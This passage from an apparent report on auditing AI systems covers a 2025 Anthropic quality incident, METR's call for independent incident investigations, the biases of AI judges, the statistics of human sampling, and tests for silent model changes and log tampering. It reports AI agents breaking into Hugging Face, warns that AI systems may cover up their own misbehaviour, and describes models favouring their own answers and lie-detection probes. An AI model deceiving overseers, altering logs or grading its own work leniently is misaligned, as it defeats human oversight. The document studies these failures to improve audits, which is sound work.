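Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so they couldn't always examine the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change.

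The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this one. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The company withdrew the change from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault there or confirmed that it had caused any errors.

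An outsider could have detected some of these problems, especially the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic credited specific user reports with helping to isolate the faults. But finding the causes required routing records, the history of software changes and the code that ran on the chips. Detection also depended on which service the outsider tested. On Amazon's Bedrock, the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not occur.

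Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status notice, declared the incident resolved on 17 September. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on live systems, but in spring 2026 its internal evaluations again initially missed a decline in Claude Code. The 2025 account is unusually detailed and includes code that other engineers can examine, but outsiders cannot verify the traffic figures.

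### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has proposed that outsiders investigate the causes of serious incidents. According to its *Updates*, METR made the proposal on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal. AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. Investigators would find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would then check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether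 the company's planned remedy would address the cause.

To find the cause of an error, outside auditors would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would also use ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

METR designed the proposal for agents that act against their developers' or users' intentions, but the same access would help explain bias. For example, an ablation could show whether the résumé model learned to penalise career gaps from old hiring decisions. The vendor holds the training data, so the employer could not grant that access. If the vendor built its product on another company's language model, the auditor might need that company's permission too.

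A full investigation could take weeks or months, which is hard to justify for one wrong answer about a burst pipe. METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish basic facts sooner. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one at OpenAI.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. An investigation of a hallucination might expose fewer commercial secrets, but it could involve customers'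 private conversations, and Anthropic restricts even its own engineers' access to those.

Sharing models and data with investigators also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR has also warned that AI systems may cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. An investigator who relies on logs needs to know that the system under investigation could not have altered them.

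Outsiders can investigate without a company's cooperation, but they may not learn much. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* documents AI agents' activity from the traces they leave on the public internet. One entry from October 2026 describes what may be an agent searching historical newspapers through five archives, and lists the model and its operator as unknown.

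## Why not let another AI do the watching?

An AI judge could grade all 10,000 of the chatbot's daily answers, a job that would take 21 people working full time. The main objection is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. It may also give higher scores to answers because they resemble its own, or because of their length or style. If the insurer runs the judge, the insurer is still checking its own chatbot.

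### Shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If one of these models graded another, it would approve any wrong answer that it would also have given.

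The researchers found a similar pattern in hiring. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction (a correlation of about 0.65). An AI judge asked which applicants are suitable might therefore make the same mistakes as the résumé model. This evidence is weaker, because if the person who rated a résumé had an unusual opinion, every model would appear to be wrong in the same way.

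An auditor might use a second AI judge as a backstop. If the two judges miss a hallucination with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. Suppose the chatbot produces 300 hallucinations a day and each judge misses 20% of them. If their misses were independent, both judges would miss the same 12 a day. With a correlation of 0.36, the paper's figure for models from the same family, both would miss the same 29. With 0.26, its figure for models from different families, they would both miss 24.

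Choosing judges from different families should therefore help a little, but it helped even less in the experiments, which used 15 models with open weights. Pairs from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a different method of reading the models' internal activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each judge's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

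Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without ground truth. The auditor asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, such as "the policy covers river flooding" and "the policy does not cover river flooding". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check misses a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. In the models' text answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors.

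Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

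k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

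By the same measure, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this dataset and two similar ones. The comparison favours people, because other people's opinions defined the correct answer. But the nine models were also worth only about two votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers, so disagreement about ambiguous sentences can't be the whole explanation.

Some of these models are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge and found that the two kinds also made correlated errors. The pattern persisted with each vendor's more capable models. The paper could not determine whether the cause was similar training or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

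### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own output higher than it deserves. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

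All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which typically ranked its own answers first or second while the others ranked them fourth or fifth. Showing the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding authorship is not much of a safeguard. The models are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning.

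An answer twice as long as another also ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it. The longer answers may have been more complete, but doctors had not finished reviewing them. The study therefore shows that the models disagree in ways that favor themselves, but not which of them ranked the answers correctly.

A model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, in which case it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Earlier studies may have counted such choices as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that one as well. On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies,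 mostly in older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

However, uncertainty can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other models ranked Sol's answers close to that, but Sol ranked them much higher.

Auditors should worry more about AI judges passing work that is objectively wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that software could verify, such as whether a text contained commas or a program passed a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass work that failed a criterion if it was their own. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. Its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code, perhaps because it misread a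 problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it. On the tests of simple instructions, the effect was clear for only two of the 12 judges.

A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking judges to reason for longer has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. But Pombal and colleagues saw no such benefit on instruction-following, and in Kohli's study step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

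The auditor should therefore find out which model the chatbot uses and choose a judge from another company. This solves most of the self-preference problem but little of the shared-error problem. Like a human checker, the judge also needs the current policy wording, not just the passages the chatbot used.

### The case for AI judges

The argument for AI judges starts with the volume of decisions. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that people can't supervise systems that make millions of decisions, and that human review usually explains a failure only after the damage is done. He wants people to set the rules and thresholds while one AI system watches another. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, but his point about volume is hard to dispute for the chatbot. It is much less persuasive for the résumé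 model, which handles 400 applications a month. At a minute each, one person could read them all in about seven hours.

An AI judge can also flag an answer within seconds, possibly before the customer acts on it. In Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, the public administration scholar Alan Shark writes that software applies its checks consistently and doesn't tire. He still wants people to make the final decision, partly because an AI auditor needs auditing too.

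Human reviewers have a poor record when they see a machine's opinion first. They tend to accept its recommendation and discount evidence against it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures do not predict error rates in hospitals.

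The effect also occurs outside medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer working through the chatbot's 725 daily flags, with a button to confirm each one, would be in a similar position.

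Reviewers may also lose skill if AI does most of the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people need practice to supervise a task well, and that AI takes that practice away. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. This was a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not have caused the whole decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial, calls the evidence on this question scarce.

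Most of this evidence is about people who work with AI advice. It is a good reason not to have people merely confirm an AI judge's verdicts, but it applies less to reviewers who grade answers without seeing the verdicts. Those reviewers still make mistakes and disagree with one another.

### People and AI judges on the same task

Airbnb compared AI and human graders on summaries of customer support cases. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, gave 522 summaries to a GPT-4o judge and to human annotators, who graded each one three times and used the majority verdict. An expert's audit supplied the correct answers. The judge was about 15 times as fast as the annotators and slightly more accurate on most measures.

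Going by the reported accuracy figures, only about 26 of the summaries were untruthful. The judge found 73% of these and the annotators 46%, a difference of about seven summaries. Most of the summaries that either flagged as untruthful were truthful. The results suggest that ordinary annotators are no better than an AI judge at this task, but they rest on a small number of errors and one expert's opinion.

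In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on healthcare administration, GPT-5.4 served as a judge and agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of verdicts, exactly as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. The reviewers did not see GPT-5.4's verdicts. This comparison covered only 60 pieces of work, all by a model from a different company, so self-preference could not have affected the result much.

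*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human labels in two well-known collections of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries for hallucinations, and two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. The original annotators had evidently missed or mislabelled some hallucinations.

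But the reviewers had seen the models' reasons, so automation bias may have inflated these percentages. When the two reviewers could not agree, the researchers also settled the matter by a vote that included both models. The reviewers initially disagreed in 12% of cases in one collection and 17% in the other, so even careful readers can differ about what counts as a hallucination.

An AI judge that works well on one task may not work well on another. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that AI judges' ratings are inconsistent between runs, and that how well the judges can replace people varies greatly between datasets. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that its judge closely matched doctors' ratings of answers to patients' questions about surgery, but warns that AI judges may be less reliable on subjective or safety-sensitive matters. The insurer's auditor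 would have to test its judge on the insurer's own answers.

### AI screening with human sampling

An auditor can have an AI judge grade every answer and have people grade a random sample. The people should not see the judge's verdicts, and their sample must include answers the judge did not flag.

An example in which the judge gets worse shows why unflagged answers are needed. Suppose, as before, that 3% of answers are hallucinated, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Then customers start asking about a new product, whose errors are harder for the judge to detect, and the judge catches only 60% of hallucinations.

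| Daily result for 10,000 answers | Judge catches 80% | Judge catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 240 | 180 |
| Sound answers flagged | 485 | 485 |
| Share of answers flagged | 7.25% | 6.65% |
| Hallucinations missed | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated rate, assuming the judge still catches 80% | 3% | 2.2% |
| True rate | 3% | 3% |

The estimates come from the correction already used for hallucination detectors. In the second column, it gives (0.0665 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 2.2%. An auditor who relied on the old catch rate would report that the chatbot had improved, even though the number of undetected hallucinations doubled that day.

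Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, people would have to grade about 200 answers to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, which would still be too wide to track a rate of 3%.

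### Prediction-powered inference

The more general method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. Scoring a hallucination as 1 and a sound answer as 0, the estimate is

the judge's average score on all answers − the average of (judge's score − human score) on the sample

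Suppose people grade 400 of the day's answers and find 12 hallucinations, while the judge flags 29 of the same 400. The judge's rate is too high by 17 ÷ 400, or 4.25 percentage points. It flagged 7.25% of all the day's answers, so the corrected rate is 3%. If the judge then starts catching only 60% of hallucinations, it will flag 6.65% of all answers and about 27 of the next 400 that people grade. The corrected rate will still be about 3%, because the correction is recalculated from the new sample.

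An old sample of human grades would not reliably correct the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can mislead when the human-graded answers differ from the ones the auditor wants to measure. If the true hallucination rate doubled to 6% while the judge's error rates stayed the same, subtracting last month's 4.25 points from the judge's reported rate would give 5.25%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer. But both methods fail if the auditor keeps using old human grades after the judge's catch rate has changed, so people have to keep grading new answers.

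The method doesn't always make the estimate more precise. With 400 human grades, the margin of error here is about 2.3 percentage points. If the auditor ignored the judge and used only the human grades, the margin would be about 1.7 points. The judge widens the margin because it wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, and these false flags outnumber the hallucinations. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, the margin would fall to about 1.3 points.

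Even the original judge is useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose reviewers grade 125 randomly chosen flagged answers and 275 randomly chosen unflagged ones. They find hallucinations in 41 of the first group and 2 of the second. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives

7.25% × (41 ÷ 125) + 92.75% × (2 ÷ 275) ≈ 3.1%

The margin of error is now about 1.1 points. People would have to read nearly 1,000 answers, instead of 400, to get the same margin from a simple random sample. At a minute each, 400 answers take one reviewer most of a working day.

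If the judge got worse, reviewers would still take time to notice. If missed hallucinations doubled from 60 to 120 a day, reviewers would need nearly six days to read the roughly 1,550 unflagged answers that give a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Li's approach of having the judge regrade a stored set would be faster, because the judge would catch about 120 of 200 known hallucinations instead of 160. But a stored set can't reveal that the judge misses a new kind of error, which is what happened in this example.

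The human grades also need checking. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in human labels carry over into estimates of the judge's accuracy. If the auditor's reviewers miss a fifth of hallucinations, the corrected rate will be about 2.4% instead of 3%. The auditor can correct for this if it knows how often the reviewers are wrong, but the usual correction assumes that people and the judge make mistakes independently. Both might miss a hallucination in the same confident, well-written answer. A second reviewer should therefore regrade some answers, and an expert in the insurer's policies should settle disagreements. Only then should the reviewers look at the judge's reasons, which may point to something they overlooked.

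### What people add, and what independence adds

Human reviewers are probably less likely than another model to make the same errors as the chatbot. They can also decide questions that the criteria leave open, such as whether a literally true answer would mislead a customer. Grading without seeing the judge's verdicts also keeps reviewers in practice, which the World Economic Forum article recommends for anyone who supervises AI.

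Human review accomplishes little if the reviewers have no power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. It distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop an individual output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. An outside auditor who samples yesterday's answers can contribute only to systemic oversight.

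Organisational independence means that someone other than the insurer controls the measurement. An insurer that ran its own AI judge could raise the threshold for flagging answers so that daily flags fell from 725 to 400, then announce that hallucinations had nearly halved. It could do much the same with human reviewers by choosing which answers they read. An independent auditor sets the threshold, draws the sample and can report an unwelcome result, although depending on the insurer for payment and access may limit that freedom.

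Kazim and Shark both say the monitor should be independent, but they mean different things. Kazim wants one AI system to watch another. The insurer could meet Kazim's conditions entirely in-house and still keep a bad result to itself. Shark wants outside auditors, as in finance.

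## What stays hidden from an auditor who can only query the system?

Suppose the insurer refuses to share its logs, and the auditor has only the chat window on its website. The auditor can still ask thousands of questions, check the answers against the published policy wording, and estimate how often the chatbot gets those questions wrong. But customers may ask different questions, so the estimate may not match the error rate they encounter, and there is much else the auditor can't see.

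| Hidden from the auditor | Why it matters | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers' conversations | Customers ask about things the auditor never thought to test | Logs, or records that customers share |
| Personalised settings | An answer may depend on the customer's policy or earlier messages | Accounts like those of real customers |
| Training data | It may explain a bias | The developer's records |
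| Rare failures | A thousand good answers can't rule them out | Far more data, or access to the model's internals |
| Silent changes of model | An old finding may not apply to the present system | Change records, or repeated statistical tests |

An auditor can accurately measure the error rate on its own questions and still be wrong about the rate customers experience. The chatbot in the earlier example got storm questions wrong more often than others, so if storms made up a smaller share of the auditor's questions than of customers' questions, the auditor would report too low a rate.

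Personalisation causes a similar problem. If the software adds a logged-in customer's policy to the prompt, an auditor without an account sees only answers about the standard policy. The chatbot could be giving the wrong terms to every customer with an older contract, and the auditor could not detect it by querying the system.

An auditor who can only ask questions will find it hard to rule out rare failures. If the auditor asks n random questions and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 questions without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, or ten failures a day among the chatbot's 10,000 daily answers. This limit holds only if the auditor's questions resemble those of customers. A failure that depends on an unusual combination of facts, such as a lodger, a home business and a fire, may never come up in the audit.

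### Testing whether the model has changed

Reading a few answers won't show whether a company has replaced its model, because the same model words its answers differently each time. The auditor has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted a standard statistical test for this purpose. The auditor sends the same prompts to the system and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same system at an earlier date. It then calculates

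difference = average similarity within the first collection + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same word or character. If the same model wrote both collections of answers, the difference between them should be close to zero. To see how large it could get by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two new collections, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

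The researchers used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as another company's model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The test doesn't show that the altered versions were worse, since a provider can change how a model writes without making it less accurate.

More sensitive tests use the probabilities behind the answer. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some programming interfaces reveal the logarithms of the likeliest tokens' probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these numbers for the first token of the reply. If a₁ is a token's average log probability in the first batch of replies and b₁ its average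 in the second, and so on for n tokens, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in March, and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.6 in April. Then S is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6) ÷ 3, or 0.3. If only four of 1,000 random shuffles of the replies give a value at least that high, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The researchers watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The method works only where the interface reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large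 marketplace for AI models, 23% of the reachable services did so.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to this sensitivity using only the text of the replies. They searched for short prompts for which a model is equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. At the lowest temperature setting, an unchanged model keeps switching between the two at random, but even a slight change to the model usually makes it give only one of them. An unchanged model will still give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, so the test is much more reliable with several prompts. The chance of this happening on all of five separate prompts is only about 0.1%.

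The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which Together AI, a company that hosts models, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

The auditor of the insurer's chatbot can't normally see probabilities or set the temperature through a chat window, so it would have to compare the text of whole answers. A new prompt or policy document could also set off the test, and the auditor would not learn which change was responsible. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing such a test does not certify that a provider is serving the promised model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. The auditor can best use these tests to decide when to measure accuracy and bias again.

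### The argument for deeper access

The best-known case against relying on queries, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), argues that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. A query can prove that a system fails on a particular input, but auditors can't rule out other failures, however many queries they run.

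An auditor with black-box access also cannot study a system's components separately. If a chatbot has a filter that blocks some bad answers, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the filter is hiding its mistakes. A good overall result, such as equal selection rates, also doesn't prove that the system treats individuals fairly.

An auditor with white-box access can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. It can examine what the model represents internally, too. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal computations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless-looking answers. An auditor could look for traces of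 gender in the résumé model in the same way. Finding them would not prove bias, because a model can represent gender without using it to score anyone.

The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. For example, an auditor who learns that a few recruiters at one firm labelled all the training examples knows which prejudices to test for first.

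*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to queries. Like Diakopoulos, it regards black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and it notes that the results show how the system behaves in practice, whatever kind of model it uses. The two positions are compatible because the right level of access depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' paper concerns deliberate attacks and dangerous abilities, where white-box tools have clear advantages. Those tools would help much less to measure how often the insurer's chatbot misleads customers.

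### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have resisted giving auditors more access. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than "direct access to source code", and gave checking inputs and outputs as an example. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

Some of the companies' concerns about access are reasonable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that access can expose trade secrets and personal information. Even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees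 observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at another AI company at the same time. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have managed similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements that carry penalties. An AI auditor could run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

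Privacy is the harder objection for anyone checking for hallucinations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners in September 2026, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions to protect customers' data. Such exceptions could keep an auditor from reading the chatbot's logs. To avoid that, the insurer could remove names and policy numbers and let the auditor read the conversations on the insurer's own computers. The auditor could also develop its grading software on invented conversations and have the insurer run it on the real ones, an arrangement similar to one Casper and colleagues describe.

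Being inside the company doesn't guarantee good access either. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who lacks access can make up for it with more data or computing power. Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out an audit task. They varied three things:

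- Access ran from the system's final output, through the scores or probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal computation.
- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe.

| Task | Systems audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
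| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | More access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the system's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them, as with the sample sizes for live decisions.

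The other two tasks use AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the sepsis model. Here it measures how well the probe's scores separate lies from honest replies, or manipulated responses from genuine ones. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the manipulation task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. With only the final predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries, because a yes or no is equally plausible for either input. Access to the underlying score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. Detection therefore required access to more than the final predictions, but it was still unreliable with full access,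 when the average AUROC was only about 0.7.

For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model's instructions told it to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. With one hidden layer, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. With no hidden layers, it reached 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. Adding more than one hidden layer made almost no difference.

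The value of access varied a lot between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. A rule that set one level of access for every model could require too much for some and too little for others.

The probe performed much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew an answer. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of honest replies are wrongly flagged, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of lies and one with 0.67 about 15%. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps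 because the probe learned details specific to the familiar kind.

A good lie detector might also miss most hallucinations, because a system can be wrong without contradicting anything it otherwise gets right. The insurer's chatbot does this when it repeats outdated travel terms.

The fairness and manipulation results come from very small classifiers, each with five input features and trained on synthetic data. A résumé contains far more information, and a commercial model may combine it in ways that such classifiers can't reproduce. The general conclusion about fairness will probably hold for larger systems, because any average becomes more precise with more data, but the exact trade-offs may differ. The researchers' charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

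Even an outside auditor with a large budget would need the employer's records to measure bias among real applicants. The fairness result does not show otherwise, because the researchers counted queries as data and could make as many as they liked.

### Checking that auditors and customers get the same answers

A company could, in principle, answer auditors differently from customers. The manipulation experiment suggests that an auditor who sees only final answers may be unable to detect this from the answers alone. The auditor therefore needs something to compare them with.

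One safeguard is to ask questions without announcing them. The auditor's staff or volunteers could use ordinary customer accounts at different times of day and word their questions as customers do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes it a design goal for audit prompts to be indistinguishable from normal traffic. Suppose the auditor asks 1,000 questions openly and finds an error rate of 2%, then asks the same 1,000 unannounced and finds 4%. The two-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely cause. The auditor should then check for innocent explanations, such as a system update between rounds.

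The auditor can also check the log the insurer supplied against customers' own copies of their conversations. If 1% of the log's entries were false or missing, at random, copies from 300 customers would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Customers who volunteer may not be typical, but that matters less here than in estimating an error rate, because a single unexplained mismatch is enough to justify an investigation.

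The insurer can also make its logs harder to alter undetected. Each night, its software could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of the day's log. If anyone later edited the log, its fingerprint would no longer match the auditor's copy. A matching fingerprint does not prove that the entries were accurate when recorded, so the auditor should still compare them with customers' copies and its own records of unannounced questions.

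A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would be a stronger guarantee, but such proofs are slow and need the company's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, and Chauvin and colleagues cite a later one that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Neither method would be practical for 10,000 answers a day.

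### Permission to test

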